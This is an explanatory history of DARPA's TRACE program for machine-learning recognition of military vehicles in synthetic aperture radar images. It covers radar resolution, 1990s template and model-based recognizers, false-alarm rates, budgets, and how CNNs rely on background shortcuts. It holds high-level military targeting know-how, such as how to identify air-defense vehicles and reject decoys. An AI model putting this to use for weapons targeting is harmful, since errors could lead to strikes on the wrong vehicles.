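# DARPA's TRACE program for recognizing targets in radar images

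## Recognizing targets in radar images before TRACE

Target Recognition and Adaption in Contested Environments (TRACE) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk technology. DARPA asked for proposals in December 2014, and the program is now complete. Its contractors used machine learning to find and identify military vehicles in radar images, running it on a low-power processor that an aircraft could carry along with the radar.

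Automatic target recognition (ATR) software finds objects of military interest in sensor data and identifies the type of each one. DARPA and the US Air Force funded a great deal of ATR work on radar images in the 1990s. The resulting software did well in tests that resembled its training data and much less well elsewhere.

### How the radar makes an image

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines the echoes that an aircraft collects along its flight path into a detailed image of the ground. The radar illuminates the ground with its own radio waves, so it works at night and through cloud. The image's two directions are range, which is distance from the radar, and cross-range, which runs at right angles to the line of sight.

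A radar measures range by timing echoes. Two objects a distance d apart in range return echoes 2d/c apart in time, where c is the speed of light, because the pulse travels out and back. A pulse of bandwidth B (the spread of frequencies it contains) can distinguish echoes that arrive about 1/B apart. Setting 2d/c equal to 1/B gives a range resolution of c/(2B).

Cross-range resolution comes from the aircraft's motion. As the aircraft flies past the scene, its line of sight swings through an angle Δθ. For two objects a distance d apart across the line of sight, the difference between their round-trip paths changes by 2dΔθ. The radar can separate them once that change reaches about one wavelength, λ, so the cross-range resolution is about λ/(2Δθ).

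A radar with a bandwidth of 500 MHz has a range resolution of 3×10⁸ / (2 × 5×10⁸), or 0.3 m. To get the same resolution across the line of sight at a wavelength of 3 cm, the line of sight has to swing through 0.03 / (2 × 0.3) = 0.05 radian, just under three degrees. That means flying 500 m from 10 km away, or 2.5 km from 50 km away. Neither formula includes distance, so an aircraft farther off can get the same detail by flying a longer stretch. This is why SAR suits aircraft that must keep well away from air defenses.

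### Why one tank has many signatures

At this resolution, a vehicle appears as a patch of bright and dark spots with a shadow behind it. Metal surfaces that meet at right angles reflect the radar beam straight back. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) includes a radar image of an M35 army truck in which one bright spot marks the corner where two walls of the cargo bed meet its floor. That spot disappears if the truck is turned far enough.

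Dudgeon's 1998 study for the Defense Department, *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, traced most of the variation in radar images of a target to two causes. One is geometry, because a flat image of a solid object changes as the object turns. The other is speckle, the grainy pattern that arises when echoes from several surfaces within one resolution cell reinforce or cancel each other. Changing the beam's angle by a few degrees hardly affects the geometry but changes the speckle pattern.

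A vehicle's condition also affects its radar image. Turrets rotate, guns rise, hatches open, and crews hang fuel drums, toolboxes and tow cables on the outside. A truck may be loaded or empty. The surroundings matter too, since a vehicle may stand partly behind something, under a camouflage net, or close to a building.

Methods made for photographs have further problems with radar images. An object in a photograph shrinks with distance, so photographic recognizers commonly rescale every picture to a standard size. But a SAR pixel covers the same area of ground at any distance, so rescaling discards a useful clue, the vehicle's true size. Lane, Holmes and Lamont-Smith (2023), in *Target Recognition in SAR Images with Low-SWAP Processing Hardware*, cut their radar scenes into fixed tiles for this reason. They also had to clip the brightness, because echoes from vehicles and buildings can be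 orders of magnitude stronger than those from fields. They noted that even a trained person can find it hard to tell vehicle classes apart in such images. Still, to their surprise, networks first trained on photographs did better on radar images than networks that started from random values.

### The classical chain: detect, discriminate, classify

Designers of automatic target recognition (ATR) systems in the 1990s split the job into stages, running quick tests over the whole image first and slower ones on whatever was left. DARPA's Semi-Automated IMINT (imagery intelligence) Processing project, or SAIP, is a well-documented example. Seven image analysts and a supervisor typically needed about thirty minutes to produce a target report, and DARPA wanted two analysts and a supervisor to do it in five minutes. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built the recognition software, and Novak and colleagues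 measured its performance at each stage on 1,528 vehicle images and imagery of about 30 square kilometers of empty countryside, all at 1 m resolution.

The detector compares each pixel's brightness with that of its surroundings and marks pixels that stand out by more than a set threshold. A lower threshold finds more vehicles but also marks more clutter, meaning trees, buildings and anything else that is not a target. At the threshold the laboratory chose, the detector found 95% of the vehicles. It also produced 905 false alarms in the countryside, or 30 per square kilometer.

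In the next stage, discrimination, the software cuts out a small image, or chip, around each detection and measures properties such as the object's diameter and its share of very bright pixels. It also compares the brightness in rings around the center with the local background. Together, these measurements removed 875 of the 905 false alarms and left about one per square kilometer, while the detection rate fell to 90%.

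The classifier then tries to name the vehicle. Lincoln Laboratory's version held 72 templates for each vehicle type, each one an average image of that type over five degrees of viewing direction. It aligned the chip with each template and averaged the squared differences between their pixels. The lowest average over the 72 templates became the score for that type. The classifier chose the type with the lowest score, or "unknown" if none fit well. At an overall detection rate of 80%, only three pieces of clutter got through, about 0.1 per square kilometer. An analyst then reviewed each result next to the templates that had matched best.

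Classifying a single chip takes 450,000 comparisons, because each of the ten types is tested in 72 directions and at 625 trial shifts. The laboratory added a coarse first pass that kept only the five most likely types and a narrow band of directions. This made the classifier about thirty times faster but lowered its accuracy from 73.4% to 70.0%.

Resolution mattered far more. Novak and colleagues trained the classifier on ten vehicles and tested it on eight others. Six of the eight were of types in the training set. The other two, a Humvee and an M35 truck, were "confusers", which the software was supposed to label unknown.

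| Image resolution | Correct answers, all eight vehicles | Humvee images correctly called unknown (of 244) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 93.9% | 187 |
| 0.5 m | 84.1% | 61 |
| 1.0 m | 45.4% | 22 |
| 1.0 m, sharpened by software to about 0.5 m | 73.4% | 93 |

These figures fit Dudgeon's rule of thumb that template matching needs some 50 to 100 pixels on the target. A tank of roughly 7 by 3.5 m covers about 270 resolution cells at 0.3 m, about 100 at 0.5 m and only 25 at 1 m. The Humvee results are more worrying for anyone planning to act on the reports. At 0.5 m, the classifier was right 84% of the time overall, but it labeled three in four Humvees as an armored or military target, most often the M113 armored personnel carrier.

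### MSTAR: models instead of stored pictures

Templates cover only the conditions in which someone has imaged the target with radar, and the number of combinations grows quickly. For example, covering 72 viewing directions, 12 turret positions and every combination of four optional fittings would require 72 × 12 × 16 = 13,824 templates for one vehicle type at one downward angle of the beam.

DARPA and the Air Force started the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition program (MSTAR) in the mid-1990s to overcome this problem. Military interest in ATR was already growing, which *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* (Dudgeon and Lacoss, 1993) attributed to the need for precision strikes in limited wars. According to *MSTAR's extensible search engine and model-based inferencing toolkit* (Wissinger, Ristroph et al., 1999), the program aimed to identify ground vehicles in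 any pose or configuration, despite varying radar geometry and large differences between vehicles of one type.

MSTAR computed the comparison image when it was needed. Diemunsch and Wissinger (1998), in *Moving and stationary target acquisition and recognition (MSTAR) model-based automatic target recognition*, described its core as predict, extract, match and search. The software starts from a hypothesis, say a T-72 tank facing northeast with its turret turned left. It uses a model of the tank to predict the radar signature, extracts the corresponding features from the real image and scores the match. The search module then picks the next hypothesis to try. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, saw flexibility as the main advantage, since a model can be adjusted to a new situation without retraining. They also listed the "extended operating conditions" the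 program would use in its tests, which were departures from the training situation, modeled on real battlefields.

A model-based recognizer needs a good model of every object it has to identify. Such models are hard to build for enemy vehicles and can be even harder to build for confusers. Dudgeon pointed out that developers may know too little about confusers to model them and have too few images to make templates.

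Most later researchers knew MSTAR through the images that the Air Force released to the public. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, a 2004 Air Force paper by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, describes them. Sandia National Laboratories' radar collected the images at a resolution of one foot (0.3 m) near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. The 17,096 target chips show ten vehicle types and a metal test object known as Slicy. The vehicles are the T-72 and T-62 tanks, the BMP-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 and BRDM-2 armored vehicles, the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU-23/4 anti-aircraft gun, a ZIL-131 truck and a D7 bulldozer. By 2004 the Air Force had a list of 150 papers that used the data, and researchers later tested neural networks on the same images.

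Researchers who use these images usually train on those taken with the beam pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal and test on those taken at 15 degrees. Novak and colleagues did the same with their MSTAR data. This is an easy test because the radar is the same, the site is often the same, and the angle differs by two degrees. The public set also has images at about 30 and 45 degrees, but for only four of the vehicles. It has no large scenes with vehicles in them, since the target chips and the countryside images came from separate passes. In 2023, Lane and colleagues still found no comprehensive set of labeled SAR scenes, and pasted MSTAR vehicles into radar images of British farmland.

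Even small differences between the training and test vehicles could reduce recognition. Lincoln Laboratory trained its T-72 templates on one tank and tested them on two others, at the full 0.3 m resolution. The classifier recognized a tank without side skirts in 247 of 251 images. It recognized a tank with fuel drums on the back in 216 of 255 images and labeled the other 39 "unknown". Worrell, Parker and Bryant reported in 1997 that images of some vehicle types varied so much between variants that recognition became difficult, though templates that mixed several variants helped. These tests changed only one or two things at a time, and the vehicles were in plain view.

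### The arithmetic of false alarms

A detection rate means little without knowing how rare the targets are. Suppose an area of 1,000 square kilometers contains ten targets, and the software detects 90% of them with one false alarm per square kilometer. It would report nine real targets and 1,000 false ones, so under 1% of its reports would be real. For half the reports to be real, the false alarms would have to drop to nine in the whole area, or 0.009 per square kilometer.

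Those starting figures match SAIP's output after discrimination. Its classifier improved on them considerably. At 80% detection and 0.1 false alarms per square kilometer, the same area would yield 108 reports, eight of them real. That false-alarm rate is still eleven times the rate needed for an even split between real and false reports. Novak and colleagues reported that the planned Global Hawk drone was to image 140,000 square kilometers a day. At SAIP's best rate, that would produce 14,000 false reports daily.

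It is also hard to show that a system meets such a standard. SAIP's figure of 0.1 false alarms per square kilometer comes from three false alarms in 30 square kilometers. A system with a rate of 0.009 would average about a quarter of a false alarm over that area, so a test of that size with no false alarms would prove very little.

### Where things stood by 2014

The Air Force and DARPA came to treat the mismatch between training and use as a separate problem. In 2003, after conference discussions encouraged by DARPA's Steve Welby, the Air Force released AdaptSAPS, a set of exercises for recognizers that keep learning in the field. The software under test starts with 72 images of a single T-72 and 72 of easy clutter. It then processes "missions" of 120 images each, with harder clutter and new vehicles, and is given the correct answer after each image. Wise and colleagues conceded that this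 assumed human analysts would supply the answers without error. Two years later, the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2005) still listed camouflage, concealment and deception, and "robust, precise identification", among the needs behind DARPA's sensor research.

Shortly before TRACE, James Ratches of the Army Research Laboratory published a broad assessment, *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (2011). He judged performance largely inadequate for the services' requirements. Recognizers were useful in low clutter, but in medium or heavy clutter they produced so many false alarms that operators might switch them off. An earlier Army review by Ratches, Guenther and colleagues, *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs From Image Forming Systems* (1997), had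 called acceptable autonomous operation unattainable for the time being, and in 2011 Ratches thought it might remain so. Software that points out possible targets to a person was a nearer prospect, and had cut the time to find targets by about a factor of ten.

This may not fully apply to airborne radar, because Ratches wrote mainly about infrared sights on ground vehicles. Ratches thought recognition was somewhat better from the air, because clutter competes less with targets seen from above and the aircraft's height makes distances easier to estimate. The actual performance figures were classified.

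Ratches's review reported that tests with simulated images had given about the same detection rates as tests with real ones but very different false-alarm rates, probably because the artificial backgrounds were wrong. Ratches expected progress to come from new algorithms, above all from universities, since the sensors were already close to their physical limits. But the military services could not give classified target images to university groups with foreign students, and much of the academic work had gone into recognizing civilian cars on American highways.

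## What DARPA asked for and whom it paid, 2014–2016

### The problem DARPA described

DARPA designed TRACE for attacks on relocatable targets, such as mobile missile launchers. To hit one, a pilot had to fly close enough to identify it by eye before releasing a weapon. DARPA's summary of the program said this put the aircraft at extreme risk in a "contested environment", where the enemy has working air defenses.

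Radar could image the same target from much farther away, but DARPA judged the false-alarm rate unacceptably high, whether a person or a computer read the image. An enemy could raise the rate further by placing decoys among the real vehicles, and civilian or other background traffic added more objects that could be mistaken for targets.

Reading the image also took time. John Kaufhold, who founded the contractor Deep Learning Analytics, said in Defense Daily's *Deep Learning Analytics Develops DARPA Deep Machine Learning Prototype* that the pilot had to steer around the image with a joystick and zoom in on possible targets while flying the aircraft. He said the aircraft was "in another county" by the time the pilot reached a decision.

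Automatic target recognition software might have helped, but the existing algorithms needed far more computing power than an aircraft could carry. DARPA described two workarounds developers had used, and it wanted to avoid both.

One option was to send the data to a ground station and run the software there. The aircraft would then depend on a radio link, which an enemy may jam, and radar images are large enough to take a long time to send. An image of an area 10 km on a side, with one pixel for every 0.3 m, has about 1.1 billion pixels. At one byte per pixel, a link that carries 10 megabits per second would need about 15 minutes to send it. Software on the aircraft would only have to send a list of vehicle types and positions, which is a few kilobytes at most.

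The other workaround was to cut the software down until it fit the aircraft's old computer. This avoided the radio link, but DARPA wrote that it drastically reduced performance. Lincoln Laboratory had accepted a smaller loss in the 1990s, giving up about three percentage points of accuracy for a faster template search.

DARPA's alternative was an accurate, low-power recognizer that would sit next to the radar and work in real time. DARPA did not specify in its summary whether a pilot would still have to confirm the target by other means. Without that confirmation, the software would need to be much more accurate, because a false alarm could lead to an attack on the wrong vehicle instead of only wasting the pilot's time.

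### Three goals and what they demand

The trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics listed the program's three goals in *DARPA TRACE program using advanced algorithms, embedded computing for radar target recognition* (2015): recognition on low-power aircraft hardware, low false-alarm rates in complex surroundings, and rapid learning of new targets from sparse measured data. Each goal addressed a complaint DARPA had about earlier systems, few of which had come into wide use on tactical aircraft after 30 years of heavy military investment.

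The earlier algorithms took too many calculations or too much memory to meet DARPA's low-power requirement. In template matching, the work grows with the number of target types. A trained neural network puts each chip through one fixed series of calculations, and adding a target type lengthens only the last step. Most of the computation happens during training, which can run on large computers on the ground.

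DARPA also expected to benefit from the chips that companies were developing for mobile devices. These chips combine ordinary low-power processor cores with graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once, or with field-programmable gate arrays, whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Kaufhold told Defense Daily that DARPA wanted the system to run on 10 to 20 watts, about a tenth of the power older equipment needed.

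**Few false alarms.** Most objects a recognizer sees are not on its list of targets, so it must be able to reject objects as well as choose the best match. This was hard even with vehicles that resembled targets by accident, such as the Humvees in Lincoln Laboratory's tests. Decoys are harder to reject because they are built to look like the target. The software has to find whatever the builder failed to copy, which may be a small detail that also varies between real vehicles.

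DARPA wanted software that could quickly learn to recognize new targets from few images. Earlier systems needed a lot of data, detailed models and operator training for each new target. A military service may have only a few radar images of a new enemy vehicle, or none, which machine-learning researchers call the few-shot and zero-shot cases. With a few images, the software has to infer how the vehicle looks from directions and in conditions that the images do not cover. With none, it needs a substitute, such as synthetic images computed from a model of the vehicle. DARPA counted on advances in radar signature modeling for this, but if the synthetic images differed from measured ones, the software could again work well only on data like its training set. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, still lists few-shot and zero-shot recognition among the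 basic requirements.

The second and third goals conflict. Software that has learned a target from five images must accept new images that differ from all five, or it will miss the target whenever the vehicle turns. But the more difference it tolerates, the more decoys and trucks it will also accept. The low-power goal makes this harder, since it rules out adding more templates or running a much larger network. A system could meet any one goal fairly easily by giving up on the others, so results for one goal alone would be weak evidence of whether TRACE had worked.

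### The solicitation

DARPA invited proposals through DARPA-BAA-15-09, a broad agency announcement (a solicitation that describes a research problem and leaves the approach to the bidders). On December 4, 2014, it issued an amendment, *Target Recognition and Adaption in Contested Environments* (2014), which gave January 29, 2015 as the deadline. The amendment's only change was to raise the page limit for one part of the proposal from three pages to five.

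Potential bidders could meet DARPA staff and look for partners at a workshop in Arlington, Virginia, on December 16, as Defense Industry Daily reported in *DARPA Seeks Better Targeting Support for Tactical Airborne Surveillance and Strike*. The agenda included a session by the Air Force Research Laboratory on data sets, modeling and simulation. In its invitation, DARPA also promised a flight demonstration in "air-to-ground counter air defense scenarios", which suggests that air-defense vehicles were among the intended targets.

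The Technion, an Israeli university, circulated a short summary of the call to its researchers. According to the Technion's *DOD* listing, the length was 42 months, with no funding limit, and DARPA excluded work that would mainly bring evolutionary improvements.

Military & Aerospace Electronics described two phases. In the first, the contractor would develop recognition algorithms and design a low-power system to run them in real time. In the second, it would improve the algorithms and finish with a flight demonstration, in which the system would identify stationary ground targets in radar images with a resolution of one foot (0.3 m).

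The demonstration was a narrower test than the problem statement might suggest, because the missile launcher, though relocatable, would be parked. The one-foot resolution was the same as that of the public MSTAR images from the 1990s, and Lincoln Laboratory's template classifier had done best at that resolution. TRACE therefore did not depend on a sharper radar, and any improvement would have to come from the software, the processor or better training data.

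The full text of the announcement is not available. The notices, budget documents and press reports do not give a required detection rate, a limit on false alarms per square kilometer or a number of target types, and they do not define "sparse" data. Kaufhold's figure of 10 to 20 watts is the closest to a published target, but it came from a contractor, not DARPA.

Kaufhold told Defense Daily that DARPA would introduce harder surroundings and target types after nine months, measure how far performance fell, and evaluate the software again nine months later. This was sensible because earlier ATR software had performed poorly when conditions changed. DARPA never published how much harder each round became.

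### Managers and contractors

DARPA's Strategic Technology Office ran TRACE, with John Gorman as program manager. The Air Force Research Laboratory at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, Ohio, awarded the known contract on DARPA's behalf. The laboratory had been involved in radar target recognition long before TRACE, and its researchers had published the AdaptSAPS exercises.

In July 2015 the laboratory announced a $6 million contract for Deep Learning Analytics, a small company in Arlington. According to General Dynamics Mission Systems' *How Deep Learning Analytics Won Its First Government Contract* (2016), the company had three larger subcontractors, not named in the article, and won the award in open competition, "besting the likes of" Lockheed Martin and three other big defense contractors. General Dynamics bought the company in 2019 and took over its news pages.

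Kaufhold's company was nine months into its 40-month contract in May 2016, so work must have begun around August 2015 and was due to end around December 2018. Military & Aerospace Electronics gave the length of the whole project as 42 months, the same as in the solicitation.

Lockheed Martin's part is less clear. In May 2016, DARPA showed its programs to Defense Department staff in the Pentagon's central courtyard. DARPA's handout for the event (2016) lists Lockheed Martin and Deep Learning Analytics as the two exhibitors for TRACE, although Lockheed Martin had supposedly lost the competition ten months earlier.

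DARPA most likely funded more than one team. Agencies often make several awards under one broad agency announcement, and "besting" may just be how a small company described its success. Lockheed could also have been one of the three subcontractors, but then the small company would have been claiming to beat its own partner. No public award notice or contract value for Lockheed has come to light, and no other prime contractor is known by name.

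### The money

The $6 million contract was probably a small part of the program's cost. Each year DARPA sends Congress a budget document describing its programs and the money for each. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014), published nine months before the solicitation, added an entry under sensor research called "Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) Technology". DARPA asked for $10 million to start the work in fiscal year (FY) 2015.

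The table follows that entry through the later editions. The left-hand figures are DARPA's original requests, except the FY 2017 figure, which is an estimate from partway through the year.

| Fiscal year | Earlier figure, $ million | Latest figure, $ million | Date of latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10.000 | 11.000 (estimate) | February 2015 |
| 2016 | 17.000 | 16.259 | May 2017 |
| 2017 | 24.759 (estimate) | 23.759 | February 2018 |
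| 2018 | 18.652 | 10.639 | March 2019 |
| 2019 | 8.369 | 3.069 (estimate) | March 2019 |
| Total | | 64.726 | |

Funding peaked in FY 2017, which accounts for more than a third of the total. In FY 2018, the line received $8.0 million less than DARPA had requested, a cut of 43%. In FY 2019, the final year, it received $5.3 million less than requested, a cut of 63%.

DARPA did not explain these cuts individually. Between DARPA's 2017 *Exhibit R-2* and DARPA's 2018 *Exhibit R-2*, the ATR line for FY 2018 fell by $3.3 million while the total for its parent project stayed at $107.813 million, so DARPA had evidently shifted the money to other sensor work in the same project. The line fell by another $4.7 million in DARPA's 2019 *Exhibit R-2*, where DARPA attributed the overall FY 2018 decrease in its sensor budget to reprogramming and to transfers into the government's small-business research programs.

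In FY 2019 Congress cut $7.0 million from the same sensor budget. That cut does not fully explain ATR's loss of $5.3 million, because some other programs gained money. Aerial Dragnet, a program for detecting small drones over cities, went from $18.2 million in the request to $23.5 million. DARPA still had some choice over which programs to cut, and ATR was close to its planned end. The 2019 edition shows no money for ATR in FY 2020 and lists "program completion" as the reason.

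None of these entries mentions TRACE, so the link between the two is inferred, but the evidence for it is strong. DARPA gave the ATR line three core areas: algorithms that adapt while in use, rapid addition of new targets, and large reductions in data rates, processing time and hardware. The second and third closely match two of TRACE's goals. That list omits false alarms, but in DARPA's 2015 *Exhibit R-2* the plans for the following year included rejecting decoys and false targets. They also included a radar ATR processor built from commercial mobile computing parts, as TRACE required. The years also match, from a start in FY 2015 to completion after FY 2019.

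The entry also shows that DARPA was considering machine learning before it saw any proposals. In March 2014 DARPA listed deep learning among several recent breakthroughs that might improve ATR. The list also included sparse representations, which describe an image as a combination of a few stored building blocks, and manifold learning, a method for finding the few underlying variables, such as viewing direction, that explain how a large set of images varies. By March 2019 DARPA had dropped these two from the description but kept deep learning.

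If the whole budget line went to TRACE, the program cost about $65 million, and the Deep Learning Analytics contract accounted for about 9% of that. The rest would have had to cover any other contractors, data collection, government testing and flights. DARPA published no breakdown. The line's title is broad enough to include other ATR research, in which case TRACE cost less than the total.

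## What was built and tested, 2015–2019

No detailed design of the TRACE recognizer is public. Deep Learning Analytics called its method deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Researchers working with images mostly used one kind, the convolutional neural network (CNN), which was new to radar. Wilmanski, Kreucher and Lauer (2016), in *Modern Approaches in Deep Learning for SAR ATR*, credited a 2015 paper by Morgan with what appeared to be the first results from a deep CNN on SAR target images. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) instead credits two 2016 studies, by Chen and colleagues and by Ding and colleagues, as the founding work. By either account, DARPA asked for proposals before CNNs had much of a track record on radar images.

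### How a network classifies a radar chip

Wilmanski and colleagues trained a small network that takes as input a 128 × 128-pixel chip from the public MSTAR images, with one brightness value per pixel.

The first layer has 18 filters, each a 9 × 9 grid of numbers called weights. The software slides each filter across the chip. At every position it multiplies the 81 pixels under the filter by the 81 weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The total is large where the pixels match the filter's pattern, which might be a bright spot next to a dark edge. A filter 9 pixels wide fits into a row of 128 pixels in 120 positions, so this layer produces 18 maps of 120 × 120 values.

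The next layer divides each map into 6 × 6 blocks and keeps one value per block, usually the largest. This step, called pooling, shrinks the maps to 20 × 20 and makes the result less sensitive to a bright spot's exact position. The network then repeats both steps with 36 filters, each 5 × 5. These filters combine all 18 maps, so they respond to arrangements of the simpler patterns. After a third set of filters, 120 numbers are left to describe the chip.

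The network uses these numbers to compute a score z for each of the ten vehicle types. It converts the scores into probabilities with the formula pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zₖ), where the sum runs over all ten types.

The network learns its filters through training. The weights start out random, and for each training image the software calculates an error, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct vehicle type. It then calculates how each weight affects the error and moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces it. Wilmanski and colleagues made 100 passes through 3,671 training images. On 3,203 test images, the network identified 97.5% to 98.5% of the vehicles correctly, compared with nearly 93% for an earlier network. With the same layers and images but a different rule for step size, accuracy was only 89% to 92%.

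A filter is a small pattern that the network can reuse for every vehicle and every direction, whereas a template is a picture of one whole vehicle from one direction. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, notes as another advantage that a single training process covers finding, describing and matching features, which engineers used to design as separate stages.

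Wilmanski's network also needs less computation than a full template search. It has about 100,000 weights and needs about 25 million multiplications per chip. Lincoln Laboratory's full template search made 450,000 comparisons for ten vehicle types. A tank covers about 270 cells at 0.3 m resolution, so the same search would take about 120 million squared differences. Going from ten types to twenty would double that figure but add only 1,200 multiplications to the network's total.

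An analyst could check a template match by looking at the template, but the network gives only ten probabilities. These always add up to one, leaving none for "unknown", so a Humvee would be classified as one of the ten military vehicles, possibly with a high probability. Wilmanski and colleagues left detecting unfamiliar objects to future work, but TRACE needed it to keep false alarms down.

### High scores and the background

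Networks have scored close to 99% on the standard MSTAR test for several years. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) checked how much of such a score depends on the vehicle. For one version of the test, Shaya blacked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of every training and test image, leaving a 16-pixel-wide strip of ground around the edge. A network trained on these strips still named the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

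The table gives Shaya's results for MSTAR and for a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types. For the last row, Shaya trained the network on two plain scenes and tested it on three cluttered ones.

| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| Newer set, same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| Newer set, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

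The background can identify a vehicle's type because the Air Force often imaged vehicles of one type on the same patch of ground, as *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) explains. The standard test does not expose this problem because its images share that ground with the training images. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) identifies another clue, the contrast between vehicle and ground, which is similar in the training and test images. Randomly varying the contrast removed that similarity and reduced the background's influence, but large networks still picked up the ground's texture.

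The vehicle alone is also enough for 98.5% accuracy, so the first row of the table does not show which clue a network uses when it has both. Shaya describes two earlier studies of this question. Heiligers and Huizing mapped which pixels most influenced a network with 97.6% accuracy, and found that it relied on the background for six of the ten types. Belloni and colleagues removed the background from the test images of a trained network, and accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. That drop probably overstates how much the network relied on the background, since it had never trained on images with a blank surround. Shaya avoided this problem by training a new network for each kind of image.

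The last row of the table matters most for a military user. When the scene changed, Shaya raised accuracy by eight points by removing the background. But even the vehicle-only network was wrong more than two-thirds of the time, so the background explains only part of the failure.

Accuracy also falls when the angle of the radar beam differs from the angles in the training images. The standard MSTAR test changes the angle by only two degrees. On the newer set, with 230 training images per type, Shaya measured an average accuracy of 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

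None of this shows that the TRACE software relied on the background. DARPA paid for its own radar collections and did not say whether it also used MSTAR. A new collection would have the same flaw if each vehicle type stayed in one spot, but a careful team could move the vehicles between passes and test at a site that was absent from the training data. The government had good reason to take such care, because Schumacher and colleagues had published the background problem for older recognition methods in 2004 and 2005. DARPA's plan to introduce harder surroundings every nine months would have exposed any reliance on the background, provided that these were new places and not just the old ones with more vehicles.

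### Learning a target from few images

The MSTAR dataset has between 195 and 587 training images of each vehicle type, but a military service may have only five images of a new enemy launcher. A network with 100,000 weights fitted to five images would recognize those images but few others.

Transfer learning gets around this by reusing most of a network already trained on other targets. In a network like Wilmanski's, a developer could keep all the filters and add an output for the new vehicle. That output needs 120 weights and a constant, so training on the five images has to set 121 numbers instead of 100,000. This works if images of the new vehicle contain the same kinds of corners, edges and shadows as images of the old ones. If the vehicle has a feature that no earlier target had, the filters may not detect it.

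The earlier training can also use ordinary photographs, which are plentiful. HRL Laboratories' *Radar that Learns to Identify Objects* describes a 2019 method that trains two networks together, one for photographs and one for radar images, to convert their images into points in the same mathematical space. The developers then train a classifier on the labeled photographs and apply it to the radar images, so only a few radar images need labels.

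Developers can train a network to recognize a denied target, one with few or no measured images, by using synthetic images that show it from as many directions and in as many turret positions as they like. They can then adjust the network with any measured images they have. The network may still learn features peculiar to the simulation, such as ground that is too smooth.

Shaya also found that pretraining on radar images made a network better at using the background. SARATR-X, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, matched the 99.1% score on MSTAR but also scored 79.2% with the vehicle removed, six percentage points more than the network pretrained on photographs.

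The other difficulty directly concerns new targets. Shaya tested networks at a beam angle 45 degrees from the nearest training images. When no vehicle type had training images at the test angle, accuracy was 22.4%. When most types had them, accuracy on the few without them fell to 9.0%, and the network labeled most images of those few as one of the better-covered types. An air force has plenty of images of its own vehicles and of older foreign ones, which can similarly make errors on a new enemy vehicle more likely.

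### The 2016 prototype

Deep Learning Analytics had a working prototype by May 2016 that ran on NVIDIA's TX1, a commercial processor. John Kaufhold told Defense Daily that the prototype processed about 200 frames per second, a speed he said was not available anywhere else.

Kaufhold did not say how large a frame was, which greatly affects how long the network would take to search an image. If a frame was a chip of 128 × 128 pixels, a radar image of an area 10 km on a side, at 0.3 m per pixel, would contain about 68,000 chips and take nearly six minutes to classify. If a fast detector first picked out 30 possible targets per square kilometer, as Lincoln Laboratory's did, the network could classify the resulting 3,000 chips in 15 seconds. DARPA seems to have been working on that first step too. Warwick and DiMascio (2016), in *Machine Learning Key To Automatic Target Recognition*, reported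 program manager John Gorman as saying that new algorithms were coming in to locate potential targets faster.

Kaufhold's figure of 10 to 20 watts was the program's goal, and there is no published measurement of the prototype's power use. The goal also seems to have included a weight of about three pounds (the article's wording is "three point device"), compared with tens of pounds for older equipment.

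Pruning and quantization are two of the ways to fit a network onto a chip like this. Misko, Kim and colleagues (2018) used both on a radar target recognizer in *Mobile high-performance computing (HPC) for synthetic aperture radar signal processing*. Pruning removes weights that contribute little to the result, which saves memory and multiplications. Quantization stores each remaining weight with fewer bits. A network with 50 million weights takes up 200 megabytes at the 32 bits per weight normally used in training, but only 50 megabytes at 8 bits. Both methods can reduce accuracy, so developers have to test the compressed network again.

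It is not known whether the TRACE team used them. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Deep Learning Analytics Center of Excellence* attributes the savings in size, weight and power to recognition algorithms that need less computation and to more efficient mobile processors. The company wrote that its team had demonstrated a low-power radar recognition system in real time, but it gave no figures for accuracy, speed or wattage. It described using synthetic data on an underwater vehicle and on audio recordings, but did not mention using any for TRACE. No publication by Lockheed Martin about its work on the program has been found.

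### From first results to a flight

DARPA's yearly reports to Congress are the main record of the program from 2015 to 2019. They cover the ATR Technology budget line, which very probably paid for TRACE.

In FY 2016, DARPA evaluated a first set of results and described them as "matching or exceeding comparable state-of-the-art algorithms". It did not name the other algorithms or the images used. The result would be weak evidence of performance in the field if the comparison used the MSTAR dataset, on which open research had already reached 98% accuracy, and much stronger evidence if it used DARPA's own images with decoys in them. DARPA also reported that year that it had collected new radar data and worked on rejecting decoys and false targets.

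It also began designing an embedded processor based on commercial mobile hardware and studying how to fit the software to Open Mission Systems (OMS), an Air Force interface standard. OMS lets software from different makers run on different aircraft, so engineers would not have to adapt the recognizer separately to each aircraft's computer.

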